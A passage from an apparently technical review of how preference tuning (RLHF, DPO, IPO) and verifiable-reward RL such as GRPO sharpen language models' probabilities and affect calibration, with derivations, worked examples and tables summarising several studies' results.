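Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning, usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the best possible model under this objective:

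$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first has a reward higher by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Preference tuning raises the odds on the first answer from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} = 11.1$, a probability of 0.92. The model's confidence rises by 32 percentage points although judges would prefer the first answer only 55% of the time and the model has learned nothing about the facts. With $\beta = 1$, the probability would rise only to 0.65.

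Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty can fail to prevent this collapse. They call the extreme case, where the tuned model almost entirely ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of people prefer one of two answers. Without a penalty, the model that maximizes reward gives that answer every time. With the penalty, if the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula above gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. This skew occurs even if the reward model captures human preferences exactly, so more accurate preference data would not prevent it.

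Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the model's probabilities match the preferences, at 51% and 49%. That would still not calibrate the model on factual questions, because the share of people who like an answer can differ from the chance that it is true. Some sharpening is also intentional. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Sharpening hurts calibration because researchers measure the model's confidence using the same probabilities that determine what it writes.

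### When sharpening causes overconfidence

The harm from sharpening depends on how the reward relates to the truth. The table applies the formula to many questions with two possible answers, exactly one of them right, to which a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward difference is 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$. Confidence is the probability of whichever answer is more likely after tuning.

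| Answer with the higher reward | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (no change) | 0.60 | 60% |
| Always the model's original first choice | 0.92 | 60% |
| Either one, at random | 0.87 | 50% |
| Always the right one | 0.88 | 100% |

A reward that always favoured the right answer would make the language model underconfident. That case is unrealistic for new questions, because the reward model isn't available when the language model answers them, and the language model can't apply corrections it hasn't learned. A reward for tone or layout is closer to a random reward, which raises confidence and lowers accuracy.

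The cases also differ in how easy they are to repair. If the reward always favours the model's first choice, a temperature of about 5.9 brings confidence back from 0.92 to 0.60. If the reward is random, tuning has reversed the order of the answers on half the questions, and no temperature can restore it. A single temperature largely repaired the RLHF models of Kadavath and colleagues, so they look more like the first case.

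### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best model so that the reward appears in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the remaining difference is the margin $m$, and the DPO loss depends on nothing else:

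$$m = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(m)$$

The margin $m$ starts at 0. The weight on each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.007 at $m = 5$. Because the weight never reaches zero, a wider margin always lowers the loss on a pair with only one preference label.

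Collecting repeated judgements of each pair would limit the margin $m$. If 55 of 100 judges preferred $y_w$ and the dataset included every verdict, the average loss would be lowest at $m = \ln(55/45) = 0.20$, the same reward difference as in the example above. But preference datasets usually contain one verdict per pair, so the loss is calculated as if all judges agreed. The best margin is then infinite, and the rejected answer's probability should fall to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Judges would probably disagree about many of these pairs, since Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects.

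This criticism of DPO comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the separately trained reward model in RLHF acts as a restraint, and that without it a DPO model can end up always giving the same answer. The team's alternative, IPO, gives the margin a fixed target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The criticism also applies to RLHF, because its reward models usually rest on the same Bradley–Terry assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to overfitting in both RLHF and DPO.

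The argument implies sharpening, but not how much of it affects the words that state a fact. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the change came entirely from a 200-token preferred answer becoming more likely, each token's probability would need to rise by only about 10% on average. When two answers differ mainly in style, most of the change may fall on stylistic words. The rise in confident errors at the DPO step in Tülu 3 and Zephyr is consistent with a widening margin, but a biased reward could also have contributed.

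### Reward models that favour stated confidence

The same formula shows what a biased reward would do. Suppose the confident version of an answer gets a reward 0.2 higher than the hedged version. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that hedged half its answers before tuning would hedge 12% of them afterward, whether they were right or wrong.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for such a bias using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other. To each answer they added a line such as "Confidence: 9", with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They also added a prompt explaining the scale. They then used the reward models to score each answer twice, once with a high confidence number and once with a low one.

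ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model whose probabilities imply a reward, consistently scored both the better and the worse answers in RewardBench higher when the stated confidence was higher. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, both models picked the worse answer far more often than they did without the added confidence scores. The other reward models in the study showed the same bias to varying degrees, and it was weaker without the prompt about the confidence scale.

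The test measures how reward models respond to a confidence score at the end of an answer, so it doesn't directly show that they score a confident tone higher. The worse answers in RewardBench are also not necessarily false. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data seldom includes explicit confidence scores, so the origin of the bias is unclear. The models may have generalised from judges' preference for assured answers, or they may treat a confidence score of 2 out of 10 as a sign of a bad answer.

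#### From the reward to the tuned model

Leng and colleagues then asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with a version trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the preference-tuned models mostly gave scores near the top, while the SFT models used a wider range. The same pattern appeared on five other datasets.

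The calibration results are less clear. Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsened calibration, but when models answered without a chain of thought, ECE fell on four of six datasets for Llama 3 8B and rose slightly on five of six for Mistral 7B. The table gives averages over the six datasets, which cover arithmetic, object counting, common sense, school science, professional exams and common misconceptions. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

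| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% |
| The same after PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% |
| After PPO with confidence requests | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 55.2% | 0.396 | 94.7% |
| The same after PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 95.8% |
| After PPO with confidence requests | 55.4% | 0.411 | 96.5% |
| The same SFT model after DPO | 55.7% | 0.395 | 95.2% |
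| Llama 3 8B, a different SFT version | 42.7% | 0.523 | 95.0% |
| The same after DPO | 48.7% | 0.498 | 98.4% |

The SFT models already stated a confidence of about 95% while getting roughly half the questions right, so most of the stated overconfidence came before preference tuning. Ordinary PPO raised stated confidence by about one percentage point, and DPO raised it by about half a point in Mistral and 3.4 points in Llama. Llama's ECE still fell after both methods, because its accuracy rose by more than its confidence.

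Ordinary PPO is a weak test of the reward bias because its training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the model had little chance to learn that high scores increase reward. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with the same reward model but added the confidence request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's estimated confidence then rose to almost 100%. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 10.46%, its ECE was 0.8954 and its AUROC was 0.5. The accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, which, together with that AUROC, is the result for a model that gives a confidence of 10 every time. Llama's average AUROC over the six datasets fell from 0.55 after SFT to 0.51, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

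For Llama, correcting the reward model while keeping these prompts lowered ECE on every dataset, so the reward caused much of the miscalibration, not just the new prompts. Mistral's confidence rose much less with the same prompts. Its KL weight was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for Llama, and the formula predicts less movement with a larger weight. The two runs also used different reward models and learning rates, so the KL weight may not fully explain the difference.

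### Preference collapse on multiple-choice questions

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), including two of Xiao's 2024 co-authors, apply the idea of preference collapse to calibration. They argue that a model trained to favour one answer in each pair does the same with new choices. Given options A to D, it puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

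They tested four open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other exam sets, using the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer letters. The DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.195, 0.156 and 0.201. Applying a temperature fitted on separate questions lowered these to 0.113, 0.067 and 0.080, so uniformly exaggerated confidence can account for roughly half of the error. The rest may be error that no temperature can correct, or the fitted temperature may not have transferred well to the test questions.

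The fourth model, Vicuna 7B, weakens the case against preference tuning. Xiao and colleagues describe it as aligned by RLHF, but their appendix mentions only SFT on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. Its ECE was 0.142, close to that of OLMo 2 after DPO. If the appendix is right, SFT alone can produce similar overconfidence. The researchers also did not check whether models that collapse more on preference pairs are more overconfident on exam questions, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

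#### Whether accuracy and calibration can coexist

Xiao and colleagues also ask whether a preference-tuned model has to give up accuracy to become calibrated. They define a target model as the most accurate one that still has an ECE of zero. Let $a^*$ be the target's accuracy and $p^*_j(x)$ its probability for option $j$. A model with accuracy $a$ and probabilities $\hat p_j(x)$ has a target calibration error (TCE) of

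$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p^*_j(x) - \hat p_j(x)\bigr|$$

where $k$ is the number of options. They prove that a model's ECE, averaged over the options, never exceeds its TCE, and that for any accuracy there is a model whose TCE is at most twice the distance to $a^*$. This gives two regimes:

$$a < a^*: \quad 0 \le \text{ECE} \le \text{TCE} \le 2(a^* - a)$$
$$a > a^*: \quad 0 < \text{ECE} \le \text{TCE} \le 2(a - a^*)$$

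Below the threshold, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error must remain. If $a^*$ is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.20. These upper limits hold for at least one model at each accuracy, but a badly trained model can exceed them.

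The claim about the upper regime is true by definition. If $a^*$ is the highest accuracy possible at zero ECE, a more accurate model can't have zero ECE. The proofs also assume a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could give every right answer a probability of 1, which would make it perfectly accurate and calibrated, so $a^*$ would be 100%. A lower threshold has to come from limits on what real models can learn, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where those limits lie.

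Their practical claim, which relies less on theory, is that preference-tuned models are in the calibratable regime, where a model can be accurate without being overconfident. The temperature results support this, because rescaling lowers ECE without changing the most probable letter, so accuracy stays the same. Their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, lowered ECE further and slightly raised accuracy.

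### Why stated confidence once looked better

In 2023, asking a tuned model how sure it was seemed a good way round the damage to its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested five chat models on TriviaQA, on SciQ (school science questions) and on TruthfulQA, with free-text answers. Its researchers estimated each model's answer probability from ten samples and compared it with the percentage the model stated. They also tried asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest one. Some of the resulting ECEs were:

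| Model | Dataset | Repeated sampling | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
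| Llama 2 70B Chat | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

Sharpening is one possible explanation. If training pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer, ten samples will mostly agree even when the answer is doubtful. The percentage a model states is separate text and can still vary.

Stated confidence looks much worse in two 2026 studies, one by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and the other titled *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Part of the gap in the first study comes from judging all four options rather than just the model's own choice, but the tasks, prompts and models also differ.

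Task difficulty has a large effect on calibration. GPT-4's stated confidence was well calibrated on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.35 on TruthfulQA. A model that always states about 95% will look calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right and badly overconfident on hard ones. Leng and colleagues' SFT version of Llama 3 8B stated almost the same confidence on two tasks, an estimated 97% on SciQ and 98% on GSM8K without a chain of thought. Its accuracy was 87% on SciQ and 12% on GSM8K, so its ECE was 0.09 on the first and 0.86 on the second.

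The prompt also affects calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, when GPT-3.5 gave its answer and its confidence in a single reply, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 on TriviaQA, 0.234 on SciQ and 0.389 on TruthfulQA. When the researchers asked for the confidence in a second turn, these rose to 0.131, 0.340 and 0.431. By then the answer was already in the model's own turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found inflated confidence in that arrangement. Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses lowered its ECE on the harder datasets, perhaps because listing alternatives leaves less probability for the top guess.

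Claude 1's single-guess percentages were worse than repeated sampling on two of the three datasets, and the gains for Llama 2 70B Chat were less consistent than those for the GPT models. Most of the later evidence on poor stated confidence comes from open models with 70B parameters or fewer. But in 2026, large closed models also stated high confidence in their wrong answers, so model size can't explain the whole difference.

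The 2023 study had no SFT versions of its chat models to compare, so it doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence. It did compare a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answer probabilities before and after tuning, and they were generally less well calibrated afterward. Stated confidence may have looked good mainly because tuning had worsened the answer probabilities it was compared with.

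## What rewarding correct answers does to confidence

A preference score can favour a confident tone over the truth. RLVR removes that problem by using an automatic check that rewards only correct answers. However, the reward does not depend on the model's confidence, and when the model is unsure, it earns the most by being more certain than its knowledge justifies.

### Why certainty earns more

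Suppose a model can narrow many questions down to three answers but no further. The first answer is right on 40% of these questions, the second on 35% and the third on 25%. If the model gives the three answers with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its average reward is

$$J = 0.40\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.25\,q_3$$

If three possible answers to a question have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being correct, a calibrated model gives them with those same probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. A model that always gives the first answer has an expected reward of 0.40. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving a given amount of probability from the second answer to the first raises it by the same amount however certain the model already is. The policy with the highest expected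 reward therefore has a confidence of 1 in an answer that is right 40% of the time.

In pretraining and SFT, by contrast, the average penalty, $-0.40\ln q_1 - 0.35\ln q_2 - 0.25\ln q_3$, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, where it equals 1.08. A model that put 0.98 on the first answer and 0.01 on each of the others would have an average penalty of 2.77.

SFT and plain reward maximisation also differ in their individual training steps. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, a step of SFT changes each score in proportion to $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of questions on which answer $i$ is right. This difference is zero once the model is calibrated. A step of plain reward maximisation changes each score in proportion to $q_i(p_i - J)$. For the calibrated model, this gives +0.022, +0.002 and −0.024, so training immediately moves it away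 from calibration. Once $J$ passes 0.35, the second answer's score starts to fall as well.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives extra weight to a right answer that the model rarely produces. With very large groups, the model's probabilities for the three answers in this example then settle at about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. The model is still badly overconfident, but it doesn't collapse onto one answer. With only two candidate answers, the division doesn't prevent collapse, and the model ends up always giving the more likely one.

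The example concerns questions the model can't tell apart. RLVR may also teach the model to reason better, so that its first choice is right more often, which would justify some of the added confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising this kind of reward can, in practice, put much of a model's probability on single outputs, and that it encourages models to guess when uncertain.

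### Two propositions about RLVR

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR, but their first proposition is too strong. They claim that, unless training also rewards variety, every optimal model gives probability 1 to a single correct response. However, a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct derivations also earns the maximum reward. In their appendix, they concede that any distribution over correct responses is equally good, but then consider only the extreme points of that set, which by definition put all their probability on one response.

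Showing that training collapses onto one response requires an argument about the path training takes, and the update rule above supplies part of it. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong responses make up the other 0.6. The scores of the correct responses rise by 0.18 and 0.06, so the gap between them widens. But once the model stops producing wrong responses, every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the scores stop changing. The model's probability ends up more concentrated than it began, though not necessarily on one response.

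A model that is certain and always right is perfectly calibrated, so concentrating probability on correct responses is not overconfidence either. Ma and colleagues add that near-certainty will carry over to similar questions that the model gets wrong. This is plausible, but they don't derive how far it carries over.

Their second proposition concerns a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 otherwise, let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to that response, and let $c$ be the average of $\phi$ over the model's responses to a question. They assume that the model is overconfident on the question and that its more confident responses are more often right. For a penalty $\ell$ on the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the directions that improve accuracy and calibration then satisfy

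$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0$$

The negative sign means that a small step towards higher accuracy worsens calibration. This happens because favouring correct responses also favours confident ones, while calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence.

The proof, however, holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration, even though the training step raises accuracy. If accuracy is $a$, the same assumptions imply that accuracy rises in proportion to $a(1-a)$, and average confidence in proportion to $a(1-a)(\bar\phi_{\text{right}} - \bar\phi_{\text{wrong}})$. The difference between average confidence in right and wrong responses can't exceed 1, so confidence never rises faster than accuracy, and the amount by which it exceeds accuracy can't grow. With an accuracy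 of 0.5 and average confidences of 0.95 for right responses and 0.85 for wrong ones, accuracy rises ten times as fast as confidence.

The proof treats $\phi$ as fixed, but if confidence is the probability the model assigns to its response, training changes it directly, and it can rise faster than accuracy. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether RLVR increases or reduces calibration error.

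### A GRPO run on mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode switched off and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their table shows that positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME24 and from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five mathematics tests. Their text gives the averages as the AIME24 result.

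Ordinary ECE fell during the same training, from 0.311 to 0.248 on average, as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Across the three models and five tests, GRPO lowered ECE in 14 of 15 cases.

The rise in confidence is more believable than the exact values, which are inconsistent. Positive calibration error, as the paper defines it, is part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet after GRPO it is 0.505 on AIME24 while ECE is 0.370. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which would be 0.555 with a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%. The confidence curve and the table probably use different measures. The paper defines confidence as the product of token probabilities, which would be close to zero for almost any long solution, so the 0.98 looks like some kind of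 average per token.

Results on other measures were mixed. On the mathematics tests, the AUROC of token-based confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence, AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely above chance. But positive calibration error for stated confidence improved from 0.426 to 0.363. After a separate GRPO run on programming problems, token-based AUROC rose on all three coding tests.

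### SFT and GRPO from the same starting models

A comparison with SFT can show whether any further training would have had the same effect. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by each method. One set of runs used 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, and another used 500 examples from OpenAI's content moderation data. They tested each model on the rest of the same dataset and on a related one, OpenBookQA (school science) or XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts). They measured confidence as the probability of the answer token. The table averages their results over the three model sizes.

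| Test | Accuracy: start | SFT | GRPO | ECE: start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest | 79.8% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, though by much less than SFT did. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of roughly 97% to 99% for the starting models on every test, and 98% to 100% after GRPO. ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the models' confidence, which was already near 100%.

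Yaldiz and colleagues then sampled 64 responses per training question from each starting model. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. They conclude that GRPO couldn't improve calibration because it had no calibrated responses to reinforce. But the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so GRPO wouldn't have favored responses with moderate confidence even if there had been many.

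#### A difference in what the models write first

The comparison with SFT is uneven because the SFT models learned to answer immediately, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Yaldiz and colleagues confirmed that the GRPO models' answer token mostly copies the reasoning's conclusion. They replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning from another question where it had chosen a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, usually giving it a probability close to 1.

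Some of the gap in ECE between SFT and GRPO therefore comes from this difference in format, which repeated sampling would have avoided.

For the 1.7B model, adding a KL penalty to GRPO lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231. The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, which helps little when the starting model is already overconfident. On the two moderation tests, AUROC fell after GRPO in three of six cases and rose in the other three, so GRPO didn't consistently make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

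#### What "base" means in this comparison

The starting models that Yaldiz and colleagues call "base" had almost certainly been tuned already. They use the Qwen3 model names without the "-Base" suffix that *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives to checkpoints that have only been pretrained. Their prompts also rely on the thinking blocks that Qwen3 learns after pretraining, and they discuss in their appendix how hard it is to find a model that is "both instruction-tuned and well-calibrated".

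Alibaba distilled the small Qwen3 models from the largest ones, whose training included GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got both their reasoning and non-reasoning modes this way, through SFT and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in them.

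The overconfidence that Yaldiz and colleagues found at the start could therefore come from distillation, and indirectly from the teacher models' reinforcement learning. Their results show that GRPO doesn't repair an overconfident model, but not how it would affect a calibrated one.

### When the answer is a yes or a no

In the four classification tasks in *Know When You're Wrong*, every model gives a label directly, which removes the difference in format. Average ECE on these tasks was 0.16 for the starting model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct), 0.14 after GRPO and 0.02 after SFT on the same data. SFT's better calibration therefore doesn't depend on leaving out the reasoning. SFT was also more accurate, averaging 82.0% over all seven tasks compared with 80.6% for GRPO, whereas GRPO was nearly always more accurate in the experiments of Yaldiz and colleagues.

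Over all seven tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after GRPO and to 0.117 after DPO, although the paper's abstract says that both methods made confidence less reliable. AUROC hardly changed after GRPO and fell slightly after DPO.

The TriviaQA results are a much better test of the linear-reward argument. The researchers measured confidence with a form of P(True). They asked the model whether its own answer was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included such self-assessments, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The researchers sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups, seven of which are shown here.

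| Group (1 = least confident) | Start: confidence | Start: right | SFT: confidence | SFT: right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 16.5% | 0.12 | 5.3% | 0.00 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 23.9% | 0.23 | 15.2% | 0.00 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 34.3% | 0.31 | 23.3% | 0.00 | 30.2% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 45.4% | 0.46 | 44.0% | 0.01 | 44.4% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 0.64 | 63.8% | 0.96 | 66.6% |
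| 7 | 1.00 | 73.8% | 0.78 | 81.3% | 1.00 | 79.5% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 94.3% | 0.94 | 97.6% | 1.00 | 96.3% |

After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy, but after GRPO it jumps from 0.01 for a group that is right 44% of the time to 0.96 for a group that is right 67% of the time. A linear reward with two options should produce this jump, because the policy with the highest average reward is to always say "No" when an answer has less than a 50% chance of being right and always say "Yes" when it has more.

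This training made the model too sure of its better answers and too doubtful of the others. Its average confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.72 to 0.50, a little below its accuracy of 0.54. Rewarding correct verdicts pushes confidence towards 0 or 1, which produces overconfidence only where the model settles on a verdict that is often wrong. AUROC on this task rose from 0.829 to 0.869.

*Know When You're Wrong* extends its explanation to PPO, arguing that repeated updates push even slightly better responses towards certainty, but it includes no PPO run. Its DPO run used artificial pairs, in which the rejected answers were random wrong labels for the classification tasks and empty text for the mathematics and trivia questions. The run therefore provides little evidence about preference tuning on two plausible answers.

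The paper also suggests that poor calibration is common because nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning. GLM-4 9B, which was tested as released, doesn't fit this explanation well. Its average ECE on the four classification tasks was 0.04, better than any of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The paper doesn't explain this result.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

The studies so far mostly measured confidence at a single point. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured it before, during and after a chain of thought. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained the first with SFT on correct solutions written by DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, the second with on-policy distillation with that DeepSeek model as the teacher, and the third with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward.

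Their confidence score for a position in the text averages the negative log-probability of the $k = 20$ likeliest next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top } k} \ln p(v)$$

The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability and the other 19 have tiny probabilities. The score isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy to calculate an ECE. It can only show how well confidence ranks problems or answers.

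Li and colleagues first measured the score before the model had written anything, and checked whether it was higher for problems the model went on to solve by majority vote. The average AUROC over four mathematics tests was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after GRPO. A value below 0.5 means the GRPO model was usually more confident on problems it would fail. On MATH500, the largest test, its AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. After GRPO, the first token's probabilities still seem to contain some information about difficulty, but the score tends to be higher for harder problems. Since the score depends on a single token, it may mostly reflect which opening words the model uses for which kinds of problem.

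GRPO performed best after reasoning. The researchers gave each model 256 attempts at every problem and compared a majority vote among all the attempts with a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence.

| Model | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

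Only the GRPO model gained much from the filter, so its average confidence over a whole chain was the most useful for choosing among attempts at the same problem. Picking just its most confident attempt scored 56.9%, which was no improvement.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how confidence changes along the chain. The GRPO model's confidence was almost the same for right and wrong attempts at first, then diverged once the model had settled on an approach. The SFT model had a steadier gap throughout, which made its confidence useful for stopping bad attempts early. The distilled model became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones towards the end. These are averages over many chains, and chain length could account for part of the pattern. In Mallappa's experiment, a similar score did not help predict correctness after controlling for length.

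### Where the four studies agree

The table shows the effect of GRPO in each study. The figures for Yaldiz and colleagues are averages across all their models and tests, except AUROC, which covers only the two moderation tests.

| Study | Starting model | Where confidence is read | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Tokens of the response | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
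| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Answer token after reasoning | 80.1% → 86.0% | 0.182 → 0.133 | 0.694 → 0.667 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Label, or "Yes" to its own answer | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | First token, before reasoning | 46.2% → 57.4% (majority vote) | Not applicable | 0.594 → 0.320 |

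In the three studies that measured it, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose, even though confidence on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions rose closer to 1. Neither the lower ECE nor the higher confidence shows whether a user can still tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The studies disagree about how informative a model's confidence is, largely because they test different rankings. Li and colleagues found that GRPO's confidence was worst at ranking problems before reasoning and best at ranking attempts at the same problem after reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues found little information in the answer token, but the score Li and colleagues used after reasoning averages over the whole chain, including the places where the model was uncertain. These findings can both hold, because a chain can show doubt along the way and still end in an answer token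 with a probability of 0.99.

SFT's advantage in ECE probably depends on training examples that resemble the test, as in earlier experiments. Both studies that found this advantage trained models on the exact kind of label or verdict whose probability they later measured. Li and colleagues trained on long solutions instead, and SFT slightly weakened the ranking before reasoning.

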